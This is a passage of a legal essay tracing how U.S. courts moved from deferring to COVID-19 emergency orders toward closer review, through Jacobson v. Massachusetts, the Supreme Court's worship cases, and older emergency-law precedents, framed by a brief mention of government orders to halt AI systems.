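# How judicial deference to COVID-19 emergency orders eroded, and what that means for powers to halt AI

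## Jacobson v. Massachusetts and how courts review emergency orders

Judicial deference is a court's willingness to accept the government's judgment of facts and needs without testing it closely. During the COVID-19 pandemic, American judges had to decide how much deference to give state governors. Every state and the District of Columbia had declared an emergency by April 2020, and governors were using executive orders to close schools and businesses, cap attendance at worship services and postpone medical procedures. *Shifting Standards of Judicial Review During the Coronavirus Pandemic* (Mariner, 2021) calls the number of lawsuits that followed unprecedented. Most courts let the orders stand in the spring of 2020, but by April 2021 the Supreme Court was blocking limits on worship and telling lower courts that its earlier decisions had made the law clear.

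The change matters outside public health because governments may want similar powers against other fast-moving dangers. One such power is the halt order, a binding government order to stop, slow or shut down an AI system or its development. How long judges would defer to a halt order depends in part on why they became less willing to defer to pandemic orders. The debate over that starts with Jacobson v. Massachusetts, a 1905 smallpox case.

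### The police power and the Cambridge smallpox order

Governors' pandemic orders rested on the police power, a state's general authority to protect the health, safety and welfare of its people. Mariner explains that state legislatures use this power to pass virtually all their statutes, from criminal laws and business licensing to vaccination rules. The states keep whatever authority the federal Constitution does not assign to the national government, so governors, not the president, capped church attendance in 2020. A governor has only as much of the police power as the legislature has granted. Wiley points out in *The Jacobson Question* that most governors relied on general disaster statutes from the 1960s and 1970s, whereas boards of health had usually led the response to earlier epidemics.

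*Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), a U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned a Massachusetts statute that required local boards of health to mandate vaccination, and provide it free, whenever they thought it necessary for public health or safety. Anyone over twenty-one who refused owed five dollars. The statute exempted children with a doctor's certificate of unfitness but had no such exemption for adults. On February 27, 1902, with smallpox increasing in Cambridge, the city's board ordered vaccination for every inhabitant who had not been successfully vaccinated since March 1, 1897.

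Henning Jacobson, the pastor of a Cambridge church, refused to be vaccinated, even after the chairman of the board of health warned him of the penalty and offered to vaccinate him for free. At his criminal trial, he offered to prove fourteen propositions, eleven of them about the harm that vaccination could do. He said he had suffered badly from a vaccination as a child and had seen a similar result in his son. The judge excluded all of it as immaterial. The jury convicted him, and the court fined him five dollars and ordered him held in custody until he paid.

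Jacobson argued that compulsory vaccination was "unreasonable, arbitrary and oppressive" and violated the Fourteenth Amendment, which bars states from taking away a person's liberty without due process of law. The Court rejected his argument by seven votes to two. Justices David Brewer and Rufus Peckham dissented without giving reasons.

Justice John Marshall Harlan, writing for the majority, reasoned that liberty under the Constitution has never meant freedom from all restraint at all times, and that a community may defend itself against an epidemic. Somebody had to judge when vaccination was necessary, and he considered a board of local residents a sensible choice. Harlan conceded that some physicians thought vaccination useless or harmful. But he held that choosing between the two schools of medical opinion was the legislature's job, not a court's or a jury's, so most of Jacobson's evidence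 could not help him.

Harlan wrote that a court should strike down a health law only if it has "no real or substantial relation" to public health, morals or safety, or is "beyond all question, a plain, palpable invasion of rights" that the Constitution secures. The Cambridge order met neither condition, because smallpox was spreading and long experience in many countries supported vaccination against it.

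He allowed an exception for extreme cases. Officials might treat particular people so arbitrarily, or go so far beyond what safety reasonably required, that judges would have to intervene. His example was an adult whose health made vaccination so dangerous that requiring it would be "cruel and inhuman in the last degree." Jacobson had offered to prove that vaccination made him suffer as a child, but not that he was unfit for it in 1902, so the exception did not help him.

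### The tests that came later

Judges in 2020 had legal tests that Justice Harlan did not have when he wrote Jacobson. Starting in the mid-twentieth century, the Supreme Court ranked constitutional rights by importance and assigned a test to each rank.

Under rational basis review, the lenient test, courts uphold a measure if it is reasonably related to a legitimate aim. They apply this test to most regulation of business. An order closing bars to slow an airborne virus passes easily, because slowing the virus is a legitimate aim and keeping people out of crowded rooms plausibly serves it. A bar owner who challenges the order has to show that it was irrational, not merely unnecessary. Mariner observes that challengers with that burden rarely succeed.

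Strict scrutiny is a demanding test that requires the government to show a compelling interest and narrowly tailored means. Courts use it to protect free speech, voting and, in some circumstances, the exercise of religion. In the autumn of 2020, New York allowed no more than 10 people at a religious service in its "red" zones, the areas under its tightest restrictions. The U.S. Supreme Court blocked the cap in *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo*. No one disputed that controlling COVID-19 was a compelling interest, but the Court found that the cap was not narrowly tailored, partly because the state could have tied attendance to the size of the building. Two of the affected churches could seat more than 1,000 people. The following spring, *Tandon v. Newsom* (2021) concerned California's limit of three households at gatherings in private homes. The majority said California had to show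 that measures less restrictive of worship could not have achieved its aim.

Courts apply strict scrutiny to a limit on worship when the rule is not neutral and generally applicable, but not merely because it burdens religion. Much of the dispute in the worship cases was over whether the rules were neutral and generally applicable.

Intermediate scrutiny lies between these two tests. Judges applied a form of it to people whom states had quarantined during the SARS and Ebola outbreaks. Mariner reports that officials had to prove the person had been infected or exposed and was likely to infect others. American law schools commonly teach that the justices effectively decide a case when they choose the test. This partly explains why lawyers in 2020 spent so much effort on Jacobson, which began with a five-dollar fine in 1902.

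### A test for emergencies, or the ordinary review of 1905

*Jacobson* does not fit neatly into any modern tier, and judges came to read it in two ways.

On one reading, called the suspension approach, Harlan laid down a special test for emergencies. Under it, judges set aside the ordinary tests while the epidemic lasts and measure every constitutional claim against the 1905 formula. Some of Harlan's language suggests this reading. He wrote of what a community must do "in such an emergency", of "paramount necessity", and of the restraints that people may have to bear "under the pressure of great dangers". The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, adopted this reading in April 2020, in a dispute over whether Texas could stop abortions as part of a general pause on elective medical procedures. According to Wiley, judges then relied on it in dozens of cases before the end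 of November.

The alternative reading is that Harlan gave the Cambridge order the same review that any health or safety law would have received in 1905, and that the outbreak made the order reasonable without changing the test. Justice Neil Gorsuch (2020) took this view in *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo*, treating *Jacobson* as rational basis review before the term existed.

The historical evidence favors the ordinary reading. Harlan quoted his formula from *Mugler v. Kansas*, an 1887 case about a ban on alcohol. Wiley shows that state courts were already applying much the same standard to police-power laws of every kind. Shortly after *Jacobson*, Harlan argued for it again in a dissent about bakers' working hours, and within the year the Court cited *Jacobson* in upholding rules on the sale of milk, a case that did not involve an epidemic. Blackman (2022), in *The Irrepressible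 Myth of Jacobson v. Massachusetts*, argues that the broad emergency reading is a later invention and that the Supreme Court should restore the original meaning.

Jacobson's formula only loosely matches modern rational basis review. Mariner notes that a "real or substantial relation" is more than the government has to show under that test today. She also finds the second half of the formula puzzling, because whether a law invades constitutional rights is the question the judge has to answer.

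The choice of reading hardly matters to the owner of a closed restaurant, who probably loses either way. It mattered far more to churches, protesters and abortion clinics, because the suspension approach replaced a demanding test with a lenient one. The 1905 decision also offers no direct guidance on churches. Jacobson had complained about his religious freedom too, but the First Amendment's protection of religion did not yet bind the states, and the justices never addressed his complaint.

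Before 2020 the Supreme Court had not used *Jacobson* as an emergency doctrine. Mariner finds that the Court cited the case occasionally, always in disputes over ordinary laws and mostly in strings of citations for the general idea that states may protect health and safety. The only directly relevant use was a very brief 1922 opinion, which upheld a rule that children needed a smallpox vaccination to attend school, whether or not there was an outbreak. The most notorious use was in *Buck v. Bell* in 1927, where the Court relied on *Jacobson* to let Virginia forcibly sterilize people whom the state called "feebleminded".

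Before 2020, litigation over emergency powers mostly concerned national security, as after the September 11 attacks. Even the judges in the SARS and Ebola quarantine cases did not think of the states as exercising emergency powers. So when business owners and churches sued in the spring of 2020, judges had almost no precedents on closing whole sectors of public life, and some relied on Jacobson v. Massachusetts, which few lawyers outside health law had read.

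### Emergency applications to the Supreme Court

The Supreme Court issued full decisions in few of the pandemic disputes that reached it. Churches wanted to open the next Sunday, and an appeal takes months, so they asked for an injunction pending appeal, a temporary court order blocking enforcement while the case is being decided.

Calvary Chapel Dayton Valley, a church in rural Nevada, wanted to hold services for about 90 people when the state allowed 50. According to its application to the U.S. Supreme Court (Calvary Chapel Dayton Valley, 2020), the church filed an appeal on June 15, 2020, and asked the district court for an injunction in the meantime. The district court refused on June 19. The church then asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, on June 22, and that court refused on July 2. The Supreme Court also refused on July 24, in *Calvary Chapel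 Dayton Valley v. Sisolak* (2020). Three courts had turned the church down in under six weeks, and none had finally decided whether the limit was lawful.

An injunction of this kind is harder to win than a stay because it requires the Supreme Court to grant something the lower courts have withheld, while a stay only suspends what a lower court has done. In *South Bay United Pentecostal Church v. Newsom* (2020), a challenge to California's attendance limits, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the applicant's rights must be "indisputably clear". The majority in the New York case that November used a test that sounds easier to meet, under which the applicants had to show that they were likely to win, that they would suffer irreparable injury without relief, and that an injunction would not harm the public. A church that lost under Roberts's test had not necessarily lost the underlying argument.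 A win was also provisional, as Justice Brett Kavanaugh stressed in the New York case when he wrote that the Court was not issuing final decisions on the merits.

These requests go to the emergency docket, also known as the shadow docket, where the Supreme Court handles urgent applications on short briefing and usually without oral argument. One justice receives the application and can refer it to the whole Court. In *Tandon*, the Ninth Circuit ruled on March 30, 2021, and the justices granted the injunction ten days later in an unsigned opinion of about four pages. SCOTUSblog's case page, *Tandon v. Newsom* (2021), lists the case as "Not Argued". Sometimes the majority gives no reasons, as Wolfe (2020) reported of the Calvary Chapel ruling in *U.S. Supreme Court turns down church challenge to Nevada pandemic rules*.

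Even the votes can be hard to count. In the U.S. Supreme Court's second ruling in *South Bay United Pentecostal Church v. Newsom*, in early 2021, the justices divided over individual restrictions. Clarence Thomas and Gorsuch would have given the church everything it wanted. Samuel Alito would have allowed California 30 days to justify its percentage caps and its ban on indoor singing.

The Court decided both the first South Bay case and the New York case five to four. Roberts, Ruth Bader Ginsburg, Stephen Breyer, Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan formed the South Bay majority, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog. Education Week (2020) listed the New York majority as Thomas, Alito, Gorsuch, Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett.

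| Date | Case | Court | Outcome | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | *Planned Parenthood Center for Choice v. Abbott* | Federal district court, Texas | Ban on abortions temporarily blocked | Single judge |
| April 2020 | *In re Abbott* | Fifth Circuit | Ban back in force (ruling vacated in 2021) | Divided panel |
| May 29, 2020 | *South Bay v. Newsom* (first ruling) | U.S. Supreme Court | Injunction denied | 5–4 |
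| July 24, 2020 | *Calvary Chapel v. Sisolak* | U.S. Supreme Court | Injunction denied | 5–4 |
| November 25, 2020 | *Roman Catholic Diocese v. Cuomo* | U.S. Supreme Court | Injunction granted | 5–4 |
| Early 2021 | *South Bay v. Newsom* (second ruling) | U.S. Supreme Court | Injunction granted in part | Split by restriction |
| April 9, 2021 | *Tandon v. Newsom* | U.S. Supreme Court | Injunction granted | 5–4 |

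## Deference in spring 2020: the appeals courts and the South Bay concurrence

The Fifth Circuit's April 2020 ruling, *In re Abbott*, set out the suspension approach in a dispute that began with a shortage of masks and gloves. Planned Parenthood's *Appendix to the Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2020) reprints the ruling, the dissent and the orders that followed.

### In re Abbott

On March 22, 2020, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas issued executive order GA-09, which required every licensed health professional and facility in the state to postpone procedures that were not immediately necessary to save a patient's life or correct a serious condition. The patient's doctor decided what was necessary. The order exempted any procedure that would not use up the hospital beds or protective equipment needed for COVID-19. It was set to expire at the end of April 21, and anyone who violated it risked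 a $1,000 fine or 180 days in jail.

GA-09 did not mention abortion, but the next day the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced that the order covered any abortion not medically necessary to preserve the mother's life or health. Abortion providers sued on March 25.

Under Supreme Court precedent at the time, a state could not ban abortion before viability, the stage at which a fetus can survive outside the womb, or place an "undue burden" on a woman seeking one. The trial judge agreed that Texas faced its worst public health emergency in over a century, but read GA-09 as a ban that no state interest could justify. On March 30 the judge issued a temporary restraining order, a short-term block that a court can impose before a full hearing, and declined to speculate about whether the Supreme Court's abortion cases contained an unstated exception for national emergencies.

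Texas asked the Fifth Circuit for a writ of mandamus, an order by which a higher court commands a lower one to correct a grave error. The court granted it on April 7 by two votes to one. Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan wrote that the trial judge should have started with Jacobson, and he turned Harlan's wording from 1905 into a test with two questions:

1. Does the emergency measure have at least some "real or substantial relation" to the crisis?
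2. If so, is it still "beyond all question" a plain, palpable invasion of a constitutional right?

Duncan allowed judges to check whether a measure had basic exceptions for extreme cases and whether officials were using the emergency as a pretext, but not to second-guess whether the measure was wise or effective.

He found the first question easy because the governor had determined that non-urgent procedures were using up beds and equipment, and even the trial judge had accepted that the order was within the governor's emergency powers.

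On the second question, Duncan relied heavily on the expiry date. He contrasted GA-09 with two permanent Mississippi abortion laws that the Fifth Circuit had struck down. Because GA-09 would lapse within weeks, he called it "a delay, not a ban" and took the date as a sign that Texas had tailored the order to the crisis. He also noted that GA-09's medical exceptions were broader than those in the Mississippi laws.

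Duncan kept the ordinary abortion test but made it much harder to satisfy. Judges normally weighed a restriction's burdens against its benefits, but under *Abbott* the providers had to show that the burdens "beyond question" exceeded the benefits. Duncan also wrote that states may reasonably restrict all constitutional rights in a public health emergency, and added in a footnote that the same analysis would apply to a limit on large gatherings for worship.

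Judge James Dennis dissented. He read Jacobson as preserving the courts' duty to strike down measures that go beyond what an emergency requires, and he thought the Texas order had a weaker link to its purpose than the Cambridge order. Vaccination makes a person less likely to spread smallpox, but postponing an abortion helps COVID-19 patients only if it saves a significant amount of equipment and that equipment can reach the staff treating them, and Texas had shown neither. Women who stayed pregnant would need medical care that used equipment too. Others were already traveling out of state, and one doctor outside Texas reported treating 30 Texas patients in a week. Dennis also pointed out that Texas generally prohibited abortion after 22 weeks, so for some women a delay would rule out a legal abortion in the state.

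The majority later partly relented on that last point. On April 9 the trial judge issued a second restraining order, which protected particular groups of patients. On April 20 the Fifth Circuit threw out most of that order, including its protection for medication abortions, but left it in force for women who would pass the 22-week limit by April 22.

By then Abbott had issued a replacement for GA-09, to run until May 8. It was somewhat looser and exempted facilities that reserved a quarter of their capacity for COVID-19 patients and requested no protective equipment from public sources. Before the April 7 ruling, the providers had warned that nobody knew how long the emergency would last. Duncan answered in the ruling that the order the trial judge had blocked had a fixed end date. The replacement shows the weakness of that answer, because a judge who upholds an order on the grounds that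 it will soon lapse cannot know whether another will follow.

### Two early rulings for churches in Kentucky

Four days after *Abbott*, a federal trial judge in Kentucky applied the same test and ruled against the government. Mayor Greg Fischer of Louisville had announced that churches could not hold services over Easter weekend, even if worshipers stayed in their cars. On Fire Christian Center planned a drive-in service with the cars six feet apart and their windows no more than half open. It sued late on Good Friday, and the judge issued a restraining order by Saturday afternoon, before the city had responded.

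Walker (2020), in *On Fire Christian Center, Inc. v. Fischer*, quoted the Fifth Circuit's test and found that Louisville was violating the right to free exercise of religion "beyond all question". He wrote that "if beer is 'essential,' so is Easter," because the city had left drive-through liquor stores and their parking lots open.

Walker could reach this result because the second half of Jacobson's formula does not define a plain invasion of a right. He used ordinary strict scrutiny to decide what counted as one, which made a lenient test demanding. His ruling is limited evidence of how judges would treat indoor worship, though, because people in separate cars pose little risk to one another and Walker admitted that his record was "sparse and one-sided". He also relied on a Kentucky statute that protects religious freedom.

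On May 2, in *Maryville Baptist Church, Inc. v. Beshear* (2020), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Kentucky, allowed a church to hold drive-in services. The court was not yet inclined to allow indoor ones, according to the ABA Journal's *Kentucky can't ban drive-in church services if health precautions are followed*. A week later, in *Roberts v. Neace* (2020), it allowed indoor services too.

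The three plaintiffs in *Neace* had attended an Easter service at Maryville Baptist Church. State police put notices on the cars outside warning that attendance was a crime. They also recorded license plates and sent letters requiring the owners to quarantine for 14 days. Governor Andy Beshear had banned mass gatherings, including religious ones, and closed every organization he did not consider "life-sustaining". His four-page list of exemptions included law firms, liquor stores, gun shops, airlines and funeral homes.

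The judges objected to the exemptions in Beshear's ban. They did not think he was hostile to religion, and they accepted that he had to mention worship by name because services are frequent and widespread. But the more exemptions a ban has, they reasoned, the harder it is to call it generally applicable, and many of these were for secular activities that posed a similar risk. That was enough to trigger strict scrutiny. Beshear plainly had a compelling interest in slowing the virus, but he could have pursued it by requiring social distancing in church or capping attendance.

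Beshear argued that people who gather to worship are more likely to infect one another than people who happen to share an office or an airport. The judges replied that the risk depends on close contact, not on why people have come. They cited no medical evidence for treating the settings alike and observed only that office meetings and airport waits can last as long as a service. The comparison of risks remained a weak point in many of the worship cases.

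*Neace* mentions Jacobson once, to support the governor's authority to protect the public, and does not apply a special emergency test. The judges wrote that the law might take "periodic naps" during a pandemic but that they would not let it sleep through one. They also noted that Beshear had not answered their concerns in the week since *Maryville*, so they already expected better explanations from him as time passed.

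The injunction covered one church, and Beshear was due to let places of worship reopen on May 20 anyway. The ABA Journal's *6th Circuit rules Kentucky church can host in-person services* reported that a federal trial judge allowed in-person services across the state at about the same time as the injunction. In October the Sixth Circuit dismissed the appeals because Kentucky by then permitted indoor worship at limited capacity. It told the trial courts to consider mootness, the rule that courts don't decide disputes that no longer have practical effect.

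### Roberts's reasons in South Bay

Twenty days after *Neace*, the U.S. Supreme Court refused in one sentence to block California's limit on attendance at worship, which was 25 percent of a building's capacity or 100 people, whichever was lower. Chief Justice John Roberts was the only member of the majority who explained his vote. His concurrence, little more than a page long, gave several reasons for deferring to California, not all of which weaken as an emergency goes on.

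Roberts began by comparing churches with other gatherings. California placed similar or stricter limits on lectures, concerts, films, plays and spectator sports, where large groups sit close together for a long time. It was more lenient only toward activities he considered different, such as grocery shopping, banking and doing laundry. This argument depends on which activities the state restricts, and the passage of time does not directly affect it. A cap on worship looks fair while theaters are closed, but it becomes harder to defend if the governor reopens them and leaves the cap in place.

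Roberts's point about medical uncertainty depends much more on time. COVID-19 then had no known cure, effective treatment or vaccine, and people without symptoms could spread it unknowingly. Quoting *Marshall v. United States* (1974), he wrote that officials acting amid medical and scientific uncertainty need "especially broad" latitude. That latitude should narrow as doctors learn how the disease spreads and how to treat it, although a new variant could bring back some of the uncertainty.

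He also argued that the Constitution leaves public health mainly to elected state officials, and that unelected federal judges lack the "background, competence, and expertise" to assess it. This argument applies equally late in an epidemic, because judges will be no more accountable or medically qualified in its second year than in its first month.

Another reason for deference was that the restrictions were temporary. Roberts described California's caps that way, and he thought reasonable people could disagree about when to lift them. The argument that a restriction is temporary weakens each time a governor renews it, because people have by then lived under it for longer than the original order suggested.

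Finally, Roberts relied on the case's procedural stage. The church wanted an emergency injunction that the lower courts had refused, so its right to one had to be "indisputably clear". He thought this especially unlikely while local officials were "actively shaping their response to changing facts on the ground". The high standard applies to such requests throughout an epidemic, but a right can become clearer as the Court decides more cases, and the remark about changing facts fits the first months better than the second year. Blackman, in *The "Essential" Free Exercise Clause*, objects that lockdown disputes nearly always reach judges in a hurry while the facts are changing. If so, this reason for deference could cover almost every pandemic case.

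Roberts cited Jacobson only for the idea that responsibility for public health belongs mainly to elected officials, and he did not adopt the Fifth Circuit's two-part test. He asked whether California's limits appeared consistent with the First Amendment's protection of religion. As Blackman notes, he answered in two sentences, without discussing the Court's leading cases on religious freedom. The concurrence therefore supports judicial deference without clearly endorsing the suspension approach, although judges who favored that approach could easily quote it.

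### Kavanaugh's dissent

Four justices would have granted the injunction. Brett Kavanaugh wrote a dissent, which Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch joined. Samuel Alito also voted to grant the injunction but did not join the dissent.

Kavanaugh instead compared churches with factories, offices, supermarkets, restaurants, shopping malls, hair salons, florists and cannabis dispensaries, none of which California had put under a 25 percent cap. The church had offered to follow the distancing and hygiene rules that applied to those businesses. In his view, a state that refuses such an offer is discriminating against religion and has to satisfy strict scrutiny.

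He accepted that California had a compelling interest in fighting COVID-19. But he thought the state had to justify treating churches differently from businesses, not just having a cap, and that it had not done so. Borrowing a question from *Neace*, he asked why people who take the same precautions can safely walk down a grocery store aisle but not a pew. In his view, California could have required only distancing at services or imposed reasonable caps on everyone.

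On the remaining requirements for an injunction, he wrote that the church would suffer irreparable harm because it could not hold services on the same terms as businesses on Pentecost Sunday, two days later. He also wrote that the cap "indisputably discriminates" against religion, answering Roberts's demand for an indisputably clear right.

Roberts and Kavanaugh disagreed mostly about what makes two activities comparable. Roberts looked at how many people gather, how close together they are and how long they stay. By those criteria, a florist is a poor match for a church, and Blackman observes that Kavanaugh never explained how the two are alike. Restaurants are a much closer match, since customers sit together without masks for long periods. Roberts did not mention restaurants, factories or offices.

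Kavanaugh agreed that states have substantial room to draw lines, "especially in an emergency", as long as they do not discriminate against religion. His argument would have applied just as well if California had adopted the same rules in the first week of the pandemic, because he did not claim that the emergency had gone on too long.

### How lower courts used the concurrence

The Seventh Circuit, the appeals court that covers Illinois, soon followed Roberts in *Elim Romanian Pentecostal Church v. Pritzker*. Illinois had limited worship services to ten people. The church asked the Supreme Court for help in late May, and the state replaced the limit with a recommendation shortly before its written response was due. The justices denied the church's request the same day they decided *South Bay*. The Seventh Circuit held that it could still decide the case because the governor could bring the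 limit back.

Judge Frank Easterbrook then agreed with Roberts that worship was more like a concert or lecture. The church had compared it to grocery shopping and warehouse work. Easterbrook acknowledged that some exempt workplaces, such as meatpacking plants and nursing homes, were dangerous, and that warehouse workers might face much the same risk as worshipers. But he reasoned that people needed food, medicine and care, which somebody had to provide in person. Churches, he wrote, "can feed the spirit in other ways", such as smaller gatherings, drive-in services and the internet.

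Roberts had compared activities by how people gather, but Easterbrook also considered how badly society needed the activity and whether it had a substitute. Blackman objects that this let officials and judges decide for believers whether a substitute was good enough. His example is the Mourner's Kaddish, a Jewish prayer that traditionally requires ten men to be present and that some observant Jews could not say during the pandemic.

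Other courts across the country did the same. In New Mexico, a federal trial court relied on the concurrence when it ruled against a church in *Legacy Church v. Kunkel*, one of the worship cases on Blackman's list. Judges also cited it in disputes over absentee voting, gun sales, prison conditions, mask mandates, evictions, dance clubs and a chuck wagon race. Roberts's comparison between churches and concerts has little bearing on most of these disputes, but his remarks about officials' latitude and judges' lack of expertise apply to nearly any emergency measure, which helps explain why judges cited the opinion in so many kinds of cases.

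Blackman calls the South Bay concurrence a "superprecedent" and says that more than one hundred judges relied on it within six months, though elsewhere in the same article he says more than one hundred cases. He cites his own blog post of November 26, 2020 for the number, and the article's footnotes list only about eighty decisions. He writes that most of the cases were about houses of worship, but these make up less than a third of the list.

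Some of the decisions Blackman lists did not defer to the government. One entry is a dissent. In six others, a federal court in Iowa granted prisoners early release, and in another, a Connecticut judge granted a gun-rights group an injunction despite the concurrence. Blackman says houses of worship lost in every case but one, yet his list includes the appeals court decision that reversed a ruling against Calvary Chapel Dayton Valley. His total is better understood as a rough count of citations to Roberts's opinion than as the number of cases it decided.

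Even so, the worship cases on the list went overwhelmingly against the churches between June and November. It is harder to say how many churches would have lost without Roberts's concurrence. The Seventh Circuit, for instance, refused Elim Romanian an injunction on May 16, two weeks before he wrote it.

Kentucky officials cited Roberts's South Bay concurrence in the Maryville Baptist case to argue that the court should not block their ban on mass gatherings. The church's side replied in July that a concurrence in another case was not binding, according to Lee's (2020) summary of the litigation, *Maryville Baptist Church v. Beshear*. Blackman largely agrees. Roberts wrote only for himself, in a case without oral argument, and the majority's one-sentence order gave lower courts no reasoning to follow.

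The legal standards also differed. A church asking a trial judge for a preliminary injunction had to show that it was likely to win, while South Bay's church had to show that its right was indisputably clear. Another church with the same complaint could therefore deserve to succeed before a trial judge.

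## The argument that emergency deference should expire

Some of Chief Justice Roberts's reasons for deferring to California in *South Bay* weaken with time, but he did not say when they would stop justifying deference. Justice Samuel Alito took up that question eight weeks later in *Calvary Chapel Dayton Valley v. Sisolak*, dissenting when the U.S. Supreme Court refused to let a Nevada church hold services for about 90 people. Justices Clarence Thomas and Brett Kavanaugh joined his dissent.

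### Alito's dissent in Calvary Chapel

Alito made the argument in two paragraphs and cited no case for it. It runs as follows:

1. At the start of an emergency, officials have to act fast and may lack the time, information, expertise and enforcement staff that finely drawn rules require. Courts may therefore tolerate "very blunt rules".
2. As the emergency goes on, medical and scientific evidence accumulates.
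3. Officials also gain time to write policies that take account of the evidence.
4. Courts should therefore expect policies that "more carefully account for constitutional rights".

Alito argued that a governor can't disregard the Constitution "for as long as the medical problem persists". He did not name a date on which tolerance ends or claim that the pandemic was over.

Governor Steve Sisolak declared a state of emergency on March 12, 2020. He issued the directive that limited worship 77 days later, on May 28, and the Supreme Court ruled 57 days after that, on July 24. Alito mentioned both intervals. The first is the time Sisolak had to draft the directive, which was part of the second phase of a reopening plan rather than a reaction to the first cases. The second is the time he had to learn from new evidence and make corrections. Because an injunction controls what a state may do next,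 evidence from June and July is relevant, as well as whether Sisolak acted reasonably on May 28.

The directive allowed no more than 50 people at an indoor service, whatever the size of the building. Casinos, bowling alleys, breweries and gyms could fill half their capacity. Calvary Chapel wanted the same limit as the casinos, which would have let it admit 90 worshippers, half its fire-code capacity. It also planned to halve the length of its services, seat families six feet apart and sanitize the building between services.

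The flat cap of 50 worshippers was stricter than the half-capacity rule only for buildings that held more than 100 people, and above that size the gap grew with the building. Kavanaugh, in a separate dissent, compared a casino and a church that could each hold 500 people. The casino could admit 250 and the church 50. A chapel with room for 80 could admit 50 worshippers under the cap but only 40 at half capacity. The cap was blunt in Alito's sense because it ignored how much space people had.

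Howe's *Justices decline to intervene in dispute over Nevada COVID-19 restrictions* reports that Nevada defended favoring casinos on the grounds that they were highly regulated, faced significant punishment for violations and could be shut down quickly in a second wave. The state also pointed out that worship services got better treatment than concerts, lectures and sporting events. Alito replied that local officials already knew the capacity of most churches and needed only to divide it by two. He added that bowling alleys were allowed to use the percentage rule without the casinos' special supervision. Photographs from the reopened casinos showed unmasked patrons crowded together, and there was no evidence that the state had cracked down. Alito wanted proof in July of an explanation that a judge might have accepted on trust in March.

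It isn't clear how much the passage of time contributed to Alito's conclusion. Most of his dissent compares casinos with churches, and in his own one-paragraph dissent, Neil Gorsuch called the case "simple" based on that comparison alone. Alito had also voted against California in South Bay on May 29, one day after Sisolak issued his directive. If he thought courts owed governors a period of tolerance, he must have thought it had ended by then at the latest. He also didn't say whether early tolerance covers rules that discriminate or only rules that are crude but don't single anyone out, such as an order closing every public building.

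### Rent control and mortgage relief

Long before 2020, judges had tied the validity of emergency laws to whether the emergency still existed, mostly in property disputes. The clearest statement of this principle is in *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair* (1924), a U.S. Supreme Court case about rents in Washington, D.C. The First World War had drawn workers to the capital, and in October 1919 Congress passed a two-year rent-control law. The Court upheld it in *Block v. Hirsh* in 1921. Congress extended the law that August, and in May 1922 it declared that the emergency still existed and extended the law again, to May 1924.

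In August 1922 the city's Rent Commission cut the rents in the Chastleton apartment house. The owners sued, arguing that the emergency of 1919 was over. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who had also written *Block*, agreed that they were entitled to try to prove this. He wrote that a law that depends on an emergency "may cease to operate if the emergency ceases", even if it was valid when Congress passed it. He called the predictions in Congress's declaration "no more than prophecy". Holmes wrote that courts owed respect to what Congress declared about present facts, but could not ignore an obvious mistake.

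Holmes noted that the government now needed fewer workers in Washington and that builders had been busy. If the only issue had been whether the law was still in force in April 1924, he wrote, the Court would have had to say it was not. But the rent order dated from 1922, so he sent the case back for a trial court to establish what conditions had been then.

Under Holmes's approach, judges can end an emergency measure by finding as a matter of fact that the emergency is over. Vermeule, in *Holmes on emergencies*, calls this "ex post sunsetting". An ordinary sunset clause is written in advance and ends a law, declaration or order on a set date unless somebody renews it. Vermeule describes a familiar cycle in which courts defer at first and reassert themselves later, and he thinks Holmes's method would speed it up.

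*Chastleton* gives Alito only limited support. Holmes asked whether the emergency was over, whereas Alito wanted closer review while it continued, because he thought officials had had time to learn. A judge could have accepted everything in *Chastleton* and still deferred to Nevada in July 2020, because the pandemic had not ended.

In *Home Building & Loan Association v. Blaisdell* (1934), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Minnesota's mortgage moratorium partly because the law had a time limit. Passed in April 1933, during the Depression, it let courts give homeowners more time to buy back a house after foreclosure, but only while the emergency lasted and never beyond May 1, 1935. The Blaisdells had lost their Minneapolis house to their lender. A court gave them until the final date to buy it back, provided that they paid $40 a month, the property's reasonable rental value, toward taxes, insurance,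 interest and the debt.

The lender argued that Minnesota was violating the Constitution's ban on state laws that impair contracts, but lost five to four. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that "emergency does not create power" but may give a state occasion to use a power it already has. He stressed that the relief was temporary and conditional. Citing *Chastleton*, he added that judges may always ask whether the emergency that justified a law still exists. The law's temporary nature therefore helped the state in 1934, but the lender could sue again if conditions improved.

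New York passed a similar moratorium in 1933 and was still renewing it ten years later. A lender challenged the 1943 renewal in *East New York Savings Bank v. Hahn*, relying heavily on *Chastleton*. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the renewal in 1945. Justice Felix Frankfurter was impressed that legislators had kept returning to the subject. They had commissioned two joint committee studies. As the economy improved, they had also required borrowers to start repaying principal, at 1 percent a year from July 1942 and at higher rates later. Frankfurter dismissed *Chastleton* in two sentences, saying the differences were "too glaring to require exposition".

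Frankfurter's refusal to explain himself is unhelpful, since both cases concerned legislatures that had repeatedly extended an emergency law. One difference in the opinions is that Holmes had a bare declaration that the emergency continued, while Frankfurter had a record of investigation and adjustment. On that reading, deference can last a decade if officials keep checking whether they still need the measure and change it when conditions change.

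These property cases are also old. Vermeule explains that the Court largely stopped using emergency as a separate justification for economic laws after 1937, because it had relaxed the ordinary limits on such laws. None of the three decisions concerned worship or any other right that now triggers strict scrutiny.

### County of Butler v. Wolf

Alito's argument had its fullest early success in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania, in *County of Butler v. Thomas W. Wolf* (2020). Several counties and other plaintiffs had challenged Governor Tom Wolf's pandemic orders. On September 14, seven weeks after the Nevada ruling, Judge William Stickman held that three parts of those orders were unconstitutional. The Network for Public Health Law's *County of Butler v. Wolf* lists them as the stay-at-home order, the closure of businesses the state did not consider "life-sustaining",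 and the limits on gatherings. Spotlight PA (2020) reports that the limits were 25 people indoors and 250 outdoors.

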